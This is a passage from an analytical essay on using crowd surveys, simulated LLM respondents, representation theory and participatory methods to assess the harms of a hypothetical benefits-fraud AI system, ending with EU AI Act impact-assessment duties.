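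That cost is some reassurance, but it may not last. The downloadable agents in the September study have no usage fees, so anyone with a powerful enough computer pays only for electricity. So far, those free agents have failed some checks, and the agent that passed them all was expensive. An agent that was both free and undetectable would remove the main reason to expect current rates to stay low.

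The agency could reasonably use Prolific today without worrying much about agents. It could not start using Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. Its high rates matter mainly for judging studies that used it in the past few years. This problem does not affect Barnett and Diakopoulos's comments, the last of which they collected in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT appeared.

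On platforms with few AI agents, respondents who get help from a chatbot are probably a bigger problem than the agents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues warn that their tests may miss these respondents.

### What to do with a suspicious answer

A study that counts opinions should exclude answers that fail good tests. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among the people tested in person. After the researchers removed the suspicious responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person average.

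The agency needs a different rule for discovering new harms, because a wrongly excluded answer might be the only one that mentions a new harm. It could leave answers it suspects were written by AI out of its counts but still have someone read them. If an answer describes claimants who have to correct their declarations every week, staff can look for such claimants in their records. They can safely ignore an answer that says only that the model might be biased.

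The agency can also give people less reason to use a chatbot. It could drop the minimum length, tell respondents that spelling doesn't matter, and accept notes in any language. At the end, it could ask whether they used AI and what for, and promise that the answer won't affect their pay. Rilla, Werner and colleagues suggest collecting spoken answers, which are harder to automate, but recognise the risk to privacy. Many claimants would be reluctant to let the agency that investigates them record their voices.

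### Crowds and models that list harms together

When researchers use a model on purpose, they know which answers came from it, which removes the worst of these problems. An early example is *AHA!* (Zana Buçinca and co-authors, 2023), a tool that helps developers anticipate harms. It writes a short, incomplete scenario for each combination of people a system could affect and ways the system could go wrong. Crowd workers and a language model then complete the scenarios by describing the harm that follows.

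For five AI systems, this produced 4,113 descriptions of harms. The crowd and the model together gave a more varied set than either did alone. Nine professionals in responsible AI said they had found harms they wouldn't have thought of. Some pointed out that the work would shift from thinking up harms to reviewing them, which is a fair concern with more than 800 descriptions per system.

Two sources will usually produce more variety than one, so the result doesn't show how much the crowd was still needed. An agency could find out by repeatedly asking a current model for harms until it adds no new ones, then counting the harms that only people mentioned. The agency would need to be confident that the people had written their own answers. If a third of the crowd used chatbots, it would partly be comparing one model with another.

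*ECHO*, from December 2025, also uses short scenarios, which describe biased systems for diagnosing disease and for hiring. It collects judgements from both people and language models about which harms would follow for the different groups involved. Where the two sets of judgements differ, researchers have good reason to ask the people concerned. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models were trained on what people have already written about these well-known biases.

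Models can also help people working together. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), the study whose 11 teams filled in futures wheels, groups of AI agents brainstorm risks for people to discuss. This seems a better use of a model than having it answer on anyone's behalf, since the people in the discussion can reject silly suggestions or develop good ones.

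The timing of such help probably matters. Rilla, Werner and colleagues cite research in which brief contact with a language model made people's ideas less diverse and their later unaided work worse. A team that begins with the agents' list may spend the session improving it. It is safer for each person to write down their own ideas first, and for the team to combine them before looking at the agents' list. To test this, an organiser could give half the teams the list at the start and the other half later. Reviewers who don't know when each team received it could then count the harms that are missing from both the agents' list and the other teams' lists.

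### Models in place of people

The most ambitious use of a model is to have it answer as a member of a particular group. This is tempting when few people from that group are on panels. The agency could ask a model to answer as a 70-year-old claimant who dislikes computers and have 200 answers within minutes.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) identify two problems with using AI in place of respondents, both of which come from how developers train models.

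The first is misportrayal. Models learn from text that seldom identifies its author's background, and people outside a group write much of the text that mentions it. A model told to answer as a blind person may therefore write what sighted people imagine a blind person would say. Journalists, politicians and charities write a great deal about benefit claimants, so a simulated claimant could easily repeat their views.

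The other problem is flattening, which understates differences within a group. Training rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, which favours typical answers over unusual ones. Asking the same model 200 times therefore produces many versions of the typical claimant and few unusual claimants, such as a driver whose income changes every week.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested four models against answers from 3,200 people, covering 16 demographic identities, and found evidence of both problems. Changing the prompts and the way they drew answers from the models reduced the problems but didn't remove them. Those models are no longer current, and newer ones may imitate groups better. But a model's answers can't reveal experiences that nobody has written down, and finding those is one of the main reasons to ask a crowd.

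Other comparisons have had similar results. Pew Research Center summarises studies in which AI estimates of public opinion tended to stereotype groups and understate how much people disagree. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compares 28 models with a large American survey on 52 questions about attitudes. It examines how opinions go together, which models can get wrong even when their average answer to each question is right. This matters for impact studies because someone may welcome a crackdown on fraud and still be afraid of getting a letter that stops their rent money.

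*Beyond WEIRD* (2025) compared simulated participants with real ones in three countries and found that the simulated ones were more progressive and more financially literate. Too much financial literacy is a particular problem in the agency's simulated claimants. The people missing from its panel include those who find an online declaration hard to complete, and simulated claimants who understand the form perfectly are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

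Before it pays anyone, the agency should still ask a model for a list of harms, without asking it to play a claimant. A good current model would probably name bias, wrongful flags and delayed payments, and might well include irregular earnings, since researchers and charities have written about them for years. Staff could then concentrate on whatever people add to that list. If the model's list includes only the general phrase "fluctuating income" for this problem, and the driver writes that he corrects his declaration every week, staff would know from his answer which records to examine.

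## Whether a crowd can represent the people an AI system affects

The agency's staff can learn from the delivery driver's answer which records to examine. They might also want to say in their report that they consulted claimants, and that claimants worry about irregular earnings. That is a much bigger claim, because they would be treating one man, or the 40 benefit recipients among the 200 respondents, as speaking for thousands of people who have never heard of them.

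### Resembling a group, acting for it and answering to it

*The Concept of Representation* (1967), by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, is often the starting point for discussions of what entitles anyone to speak for others. It distinguishes four views of representation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out. The table applies them to the 40 benefit recipients.

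| View | What a representative does | The 40 benefit recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | resembles the people represented, or shares their experiences | share at least one experience, if their profiles are accurate |
| Substantive | acts in those people's interests | can point out harms, but take no decisions |
| Symbolic | stands for those people in their eyes | do not, because other claimants don't know about them |
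| Formal | has authority from those people and is accountable to them | have no such authority and nobody to answer to |

A paid panel is best at resembling the people affected, and the agency can increase that resemblance by recruiting more claimants. But recruiting them doesn't make them representatives. In Pitkin's view, a representative must serve other people's interests and take account of what they want. A driver on the panel might suggest that the agency take earnings figures straight from employers. This would save him from correcting his declarations, but it could hurt a claimant whose employer reports late. He would do nothing wrong by ignoring her, since nobody asked him to think about her, but he wouldn't be representing her.

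Brown (2006), in *Citizen Panels and the Concept of Representation*, examines citizen panels, a more ambitious way of involving the public. These panels, such as citizens' juries, bring lay people together for a few days to question experts about a policy and give advice. The organisers choose members at least partly at random. Brown argues that this gives members a "lay authority" to contribute from their own experience, but no authority to act for anyone else. They also aren't accountable to the public, because people can be held accountable for what they have done, as when voters remove a councillor who broke a promise, but not for who they are.

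Respondents on an online platform select themselves, never question an expert and never have to defend their arguments to one another.

In Brown's account, democratic representation combines authorisation, accountability, expertise, participation and resemblance, but no single institution, including a citizen panel, has to supply all five. By that standard, a crowd study can be a useful part of a system in which somebody else is accountable. The agency's managers answer to a minister, and claimants can vote, complain or go to court. The study does harm if managers treat it as a substitute for any of this.

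Some citizen panels have also persuaded lawmakers to promise to either adopt the panel's recommendations or publicly explain why not. The agency could copy this cheaply by publishing every distinct harm that respondents named, along with its reply to each. Claimants still couldn't punish a bad reply, but they could dispute the agency's reasons.

### Why resemblance still matters

Two arguments for choosing representatives who resemble a group also support recruiting claimants. Anne Phillips argues that members of excluded groups raise interests that everyone else overlooks. Jane Mansbridge considers resemblance most useful in some circumstances, such as when a group distrusts those in power or hasn't yet worked out what its interests are. Both apply to a new fraud model, because claimants have reason to distrust the agency and few will have considered what they want from a system that doesn't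 exist yet.

Neither argument implies that one member of a group can speak for the rest. Iris Marion Young, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, warned that a Latino representative might speak for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. People in the same demographic group may not even share opinions. Moreira and colleagues found that prominent women and people of colour in AI often held different views from the same groups in the public.

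People can also become representatives without knowing it. The philosopher Wendy Salkin calls someone an informal representative if an audience treats them as speaking for a group that never chose them. An audience can do this by attributing one person's statement to the whole group, or by relying on that person for information about what the group wants. The 40 benefit recipients, who thought they were taking a short survey, would become informal representatives once managers read their answers as the opinion of claimants.

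The agency can avoid some of this through careful wording. It can write "Twelve of the 40 respondents who receive benefits mentioned delayed payments," which reports only what the study found, instead of "Claimants fear delayed payments," which generalizes from those twelve people to all claimants.

Salkin also argues that someone outside a group may sometimes represent it, for example when speaking up would expose a member to serious harm. This could easily happen here, because a claimant who explains how honest people end up misreporting their income may be admitting to doing it, which is what the agency investigates. A welfare adviser could describe the same problem without identifying anyone.

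### A small group in a large sample

Statisticians use "representative" in a different sense, which has also changed over time. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace several uses of the word, including typicality, a proportionate match to the population and broad coverage. In the 1890s, the statistician Anders Kiaer promoted samples that would form an "approximate miniature" of a population, hoping that a sample that matched the population on known characteristics would also match it on unknown ones. Chasalow and Levy point out that no sample can match its population on every characteristic.

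Even a sample that perfectly matched the population would be a poor tool for discovering what small groups know. A group that makes up 2% of the population gets four places in a proportionate sample of 200. An agency looking for overlooked harms needs enough people from each group more than it needs the right proportions, and it can calculate how many people that takes.

Suppose a group makes up a share g of the sample, and a fraction q of its members would name an impact that nobody outside the group would name. Each respondent then has a chance of gq of naming it. Putting gq in place of p in the first section's formula gives the chance that at least one of n respondents does so:

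1 − (1 − gq)ⁿ

With g = 2% and q = 30%, each respondent has a 0.6% chance of naming the impact. The agency's 200 respondents would have a 70% chance of including at least one who names it, and the agency would need about 500 to raise that chance to 95%. If it recruited only members of the group, g would be 100% and nine respondents would be enough, because 1 − 0.7⁹ is 96%.

| Group's share of the sample | Members who would name the impact | General sample needed for a 95% chance | Group members needed if recruited directly |
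|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 498 | 9 |
| 1% | 30% | 998 | 9 |
| 0.2% | 30% | 4,992 | 9 |
| 2% | 10% | 1,497 | 29 |

Halving the group's share doubles the general sample needed but does not affect direct recruitment. A general sample of 498 contains about ten members of a group that makes up 2% of it, so to reach those ten, the agency also pays roughly 490 other people.

Kieslich and colleagues paid £11 for each story. At that rate, 498 answers would cost about £5,500. Finding and interviewing nine members of the group would cost less, unless each interview cost more than about £600, including staff time, travel and an interpreter.

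The comparison favours the general sample much more when the agency doesn't know which groups to look for. Suppose each of 20 groups makes up 2% of the sample and has one such impact. The same 498 respondents would on average bring up 19 of the 20, whereas direct recruitment would take 180 interviews. Direct recruitment would be cheaper only if an interview cost less than about £30. The agency would also have to know about all 20 groups beforehand, and it might never have thought of people with irregular earnings as a group.

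It makes sense to use both methods, starting with the general sample. If the driver's answer is the only one of its kind, staff would know from it to look for nine or more people whose income changes every week. Those people could tell staff whether his problem is common among them and what he left out.

### The assumption of independence

The formula assumes that respondents answer independently and that each has the same chance of naming the impact. Panel members who work alone come reasonably close to this, though a misleading description could lead all of them to miss the same harm. People recruited directly may be much less independent. Suppose the agency finds its nine people through three support groups, and the members of each group have discussed their experiences so thoroughly that they all give the same answer. The agency then has three independent answers rather than nine, and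 its chance of hearing about the impact falls from 96% to 66%.

This is an extreme case, but it is a reason to recruit a few people from each of several places. The agency should also ask people for their own experiences before they hear one another's. Discussion afterwards may still help people notice that they have the same problem.

Researchers don't know before a study what share of the group would name a given impact. If they recruit nine people and hear nothing new, they can rule out a common experience in the group more confidently than a rare one. If only one member in ten would name the impact, nine people have a 61% chance of including at least one who would.

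### What a larger sample leaves unsolved

A larger sample can't include people who never join the platform, for whom g is zero. Four other problems remain however many answers the agency buys.

Recruiting people from each affected group can still miss differences within the group. Kieslich and colleagues analysed 41 stories by content creators. If 30% of all creators would have named an impact, at least one of the 41 stories would almost certainly have included it. But suppose that only a particular kind of creator, one in twenty of them, knew about the impact, and 30% of those would have named it. The chance that any of the stories included it then falls to 46%. "Benefit claimants" is at least as broad a category. It could include a driver with three employers, a woman who left work to care for her father and a man who can't read the agency's letters.

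The formula gives the chance that somebody writes an impact down, but the coder also has to notice it. If coders file four out of five answers that mention the impact under a broad code such as "bias" and never look at them again, the sample needed for a 95% chance of noticing it rises from about 500 to about 2,500. The number could be higher still, because this estimate assumes that coders overlook answers at random. If the codebook has no suitable category, they could misfile every answer that mentions the impact.

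**Ranking by frequency.** In the example with a 2% group, about three of the 498 respondents would name the impact. If 30% of all respondents mentioned stolen bank details, that concern would have about 150 mentions. With ten times as many respondents, the counts would be about 30 and 1,500, so the order would stay the same. A manager who reads only the ten most common concerns would miss the rare one. The agency should rank harms by how badly they could hurt someone and how easily it can check them, and treat the number of mentions as separate information.

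Respondents usually receive a payment and hear nothing more. They don't find out whether anyone checked what they said, so they can't object if staff misunderstood it. Asking 20 respondents a follow-up question would address this better than collecting 2,000 more answers.

### From consultation to control

These problems concern how well the agency listens. Respondents also have no influence over what it does next. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, distinguish four levels of participation:

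| Level | What participants do | An example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | state their preferences or concerns | 200 people answer a survey about the fraud model |
| Include | discuss options that others have drafted | claimants and staff compare three versions of the model |
| Collaborate | help to create the options | claimants help decide which data the model may use |
| Own | shape the process and decide its outcome | claimants decide whether the agency should have a model at all |

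Crowd studies usually consult people, but they can do more. Barnett and colleagues argue in their review of scenario studies that the method can serve at all four levels, depending on how researchers use it. For example, a group of claimants could write scenarios, choose which to act on and decide what to do about them. The level depends on who has control, not on whether people fill in a form or write a story.

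Delgado and colleagues used their levels to examine 80 research papers that described participatory AI design. Most of the projects were closer to a survey than to shared control:

- All 80 sought participants' views on the user interface, but only eight let them influence the type of model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds.
- Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects. In the other six, they worked through relationships with community groups.
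- Of the 68 projects that collected people's preferences or values through methods such as surveys and interviews, 57 did so only once.
- Community members stayed involved throughout the project in three of the 80.
- No project let participants rule out AI.

The last result partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers. They looked for descriptions of AI systems that had been designed, so they would probably have left out any project that participants stopped at the start. The other figures are more informative, and the researchers' 12 interviews with people who wrote these papers help explain them. Interviewees described short deadlines, managers' targets, uncertain funding and pressure on academics to publish quickly.

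Asking people only once is a weakness even when the sole aim is to learn their opinions. One interviewee had worked on a system for allocating resources. Participants first thought about what was available near them, but as they compared options, some started to consider poverty and income as well. By the end, many had changed their priorities. A survey that stopped after the first question would have recorded only their initial opinions.

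Many projects also used stand-ins. Teachers played children, trained actors played patients, and staff at a technology company spoke for customers who shared their background. One interviewee admitted that a project had left out the people the team most wanted to help. Asking ordinary panel members to imagine being claimants has the same weakness. A stand-in may think of something useful, but nobody should record it as a claimant's view.

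### The charge of participation-washing

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against "participation-washing", in which organisations use the language of participation to cover exploitative arrangements or decisions they have already made. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Work includes labelling images for money and the clicks with which people unknowingly improve commercial systems. Consultation is short-term and happens when the organisers want it. Participation as justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides.

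Taking part in a paid impact study is work as well as consultation. As work, it meets some of the demands that Sloane and colleagues make, since respondents know they are taking part, consent to it and are paid. It is hard to argue that someone paid £11 to write a short story about the news has suffered much of an injustice, provided the fee is fair for the time it takes.

The study is easier to criticise as a form of consultation. Sloane and colleagues want organisers to design each consultation for its context and to check that they are asking the right people. A standard survey on a general platform meets neither requirement. It appeals to organisations precisely because they can reuse it for the next system by changing only the description.

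Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, add that including people isn't the same as letting them participate, because someone can belong to a group and never get to speak or vote. They also observe that invitations to participate usually miss the people who are worst off, such as those who have little time, read poorly or don't know the right people. Their historical example of co-optation is British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s. The British ruled through local chiefs, which gave an appearance of participation while making people obey colonial rules. An online survey is very different from colonial rule, but the example shows that involving local people can strengthen whoever is already in charge.

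Birhane and colleagues' most important objection is that participatory exercises lack the legitimacy to replace democratic politics, particularly when a decision involves the coercive power of the state. For example, a benefits agency can stop the money someone needs for rent. Its authority to do that has to come from law and from officials whom citizens can remove, and 200 favourable survey answers don't add to that authority.

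Kieslich and colleagues say that participatory approaches can be seen as a way to "democratize" impact assessment. This is true in that more kinds of people get to say what might go wrong. But democracy also requires that people have power over the result, and respondents in their study had no such power.

### Is a little participation better than none?

Several of the researchers Delgado and colleagues interviewed defended limited participation. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but that this was "better than nothing". Delgado and colleagues reply that limited participation can be worse than nothing if it exploits participants, reinforces inequalities of power or replaces more meaningful involvement.

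Both sides can be right, because the answer depends on what the agency would have done without the survey. If it would have asked nobody, a survey that turns up the driver's problem is a clear improvement, since claimants gain from a better model even if they had no say in it. But if a manager cancels three planned meetings with a council of claimants because the survey is quicker and has 200 participants instead of 15, claimants lose a body that could study the proposal, agree on a position and complain if the agency ignored it.

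Amsterdam's Participation Council did all of this. It could not stop the experiment, but its written demand to end it was on record when the experiment failed. Managers who want to avoid such demands may well choose a survey instead.

An agency can reduce the risk that a survey will replace consultation with affected people by deciding beforehand what the survey is for. It could commit to using the answers only to find harms, and to presenting those harms to a body that includes claimants. It should also say in its report that no respondent approved the system on anyone's behalf. These steps won't give respondents any power, but they make it harder to cite the survey later as proof of consent.

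### Community-based elicitation

Researchers who want more than consultation can begin with a community instead of a platform. Moreira and colleagues cite STELA, a method for working out with communities which norms an AI system should follow. An impact study is about what a system might do to people, but the two overlap because people often arrive at a norm by thinking about a harm. Moreira and colleagues also cite a toolkit by Anna Kawakami and co-authors for early discussions in government about whether an AI system should go ahead. No project in the review by Delgado and colleagues left open the possibility of not going ahead.

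The best-documented examples of community control come from language technology. Birhane and colleagues describe Masakhane, a community of more than 400 people from over 20 countries who organised themselves online to improve machine translation for African languages. They set no entry requirements, moved freely between roles and voted on meeting agendas. They produced 46 benchmarks, including ones for translation from English into 39 African languages.

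In New Zealand, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language over ten days in 2018. They then refused to give companies the data, because they wanted any resulting technology to come from Māori people and benefit them. Survey respondents have no comparable power. They can decline to answer, but they can't take an answer back when an agency uses it to justify a system they oppose.

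These projects show that large groups can manage demanding technical work themselves. They are weaker evidence that such groups can find harms, because both communities were building something they wanted. Claimants didn't ask for a fraud model, and many wouldn't want to spend months improving one. Communities that control their own work can also still be exploited. Birhane and colleagues point out that companies could use Masakhane's openly shared work in their own products and give little back.

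### Audits led by everyday users

People sometimes investigate a system without waiting for anyone to invite them. Kingsley (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, summarises a study of four cases in which people used Twitter to examine possible bias:

| System | What some users suspected | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's image cropping | it favoured white faces over Black ones | an audit by the operator or an authority |
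| ImageNet Roulette, an art project that labelled photographs of people | its labels were biased | an audit by the operator or an authority |
| Apple Card, a credit card from Goldman Sachs | women got lower credit limits than men | an audit by New York's state government |
| Portrait AI, which turned selfies into old-fashioned portraits | it changed people's race | none reported |

In the first three cases, most people contributed a single tweet, and activity rose sharply after the first reports. Kingsley concludes that many people who each send one tweet may achieve more than a comprehensive statistical audit. The cases don't quite support that comparison, because the tweets prompted somebody to carry out an audit, and the public pressure would have achieved little without one. An audit also doesn't prove that the users' suspicions were correct.

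The Portrait AI case shows how much these efforts depend on attention. A few users noticed the bias, but most people who shared their portraits didn't mention it. Kingsley suggests this may be because no journalist or celebrity had raised the issue. Three of the four cases got a response, but the researchers chose the cases, so this doesn't show how often users succeed. Many complaints probably never get enough attention to become a case.

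Users can also investigate only what they can observe. Anyone could upload a photograph to Twitter and see where it was cropped, but users couldn't test the Apple Card's algorithm directly, so married couples had to compare their credit limits. Benefit claimants couldn't run the fraud model on a test case either, and one letter wouldn't show whether others with similar earnings were treated the same way. They might find a pattern by comparing letters at an advice centre, but some of them would already have lost payments by then, whereas a crowd study can take place before the agency builds anything.

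### Recruiting through civil-society groups

A welfare-rights charity, a tenants' union or a migrants' association can introduce the agency to people who never use survey platforms. Advisers at these organisations have often seen hundreds of cases, so they may also know which problems recur. And people who distrust the agency may be willing to talk to someone they already know.

The charity also has limits. It meets people who asked for help, and may know little about those who gave up. Its leaders may care most about problems that affect their active members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Dara Strolovitch on representatives who share a group's identity but fail its least well-off members. An organisation that depends on the agency for money might also soften its criticism. The agency can address some of these problems by recruiting through several groups, paying them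 for their time and speaking directly to claimants as well as staff.

The table below compares the options for the benefits agency. Costs and reach vary by project, and none of the studies directly compares all of these methods.

| Method | Cost | Reach | Who sets the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid online panel | about £5,500 for 498 answers at £11 each, before platform fees and analysis | hundreds of people within hours or days, but only platform members | the agency |
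| Interviews through civil-society groups | low for nine people, but much higher for many groups, with payments to the organisations | people known to those groups, including some who are never online | the agency, or both together |
| Community-based elicitation | months of staff time, and funding that lasts | usually one community, in depth | the community and the researchers, or the community alone |
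| Audits led by users | almost nothing for the agency, and unpaid time for users | anyone who hears about it and can observe the system | users |
| A standing council of claimants | regular meetings, expenses and support | a few members, who can consult others | the agency and the council |

Methods that give people more control over the questions generally take longer or start after the system is in use, which is a good reason to combine methods. The agency could run a panel study while the model is still an idea, follow up the unusual answers through charities, and take the results to a council. Once the model is running, the agency could publish enough information for claimants to check their own treatment.

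Who writes the survey matters more than the order of the first two steps. If claimants help draft the open question, the agency may avoid wording that only its staff understand. The council could also decide which answers to follow up, so that the people who built the fraud model can't dismiss answers they find inconvenient.

### What European law will require

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies and some companies to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use certain high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, so a tool like Amsterdam's would probably qualify. The assessment must identify the categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect and the specific harms they could face. It must also describe how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if those harms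 occur, including how it will handle complaints.

The duty was due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), postponed it to December 2, 2027 for these systems.

The article requires organisations to consider affected people but not to consult them. The Act's preamble suggests only that organisations could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil-society organisations. An agency could therefore meet the requirement with a list its own staff wrote, or with 200 answers from a survey platform.

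Making participation compulsory wouldn't necessarily help. Sloane and colleagues describe how some cities began requiring public workshops before approving building projects. Such workshops can become a performance in which experts ignore what people say. Regulators could guard against this by asking about results as well as procedure. For each serious harm in an assessment, they could ask who raised it, what the agency changed in response, and whether anyone reported back to the people who raised it.
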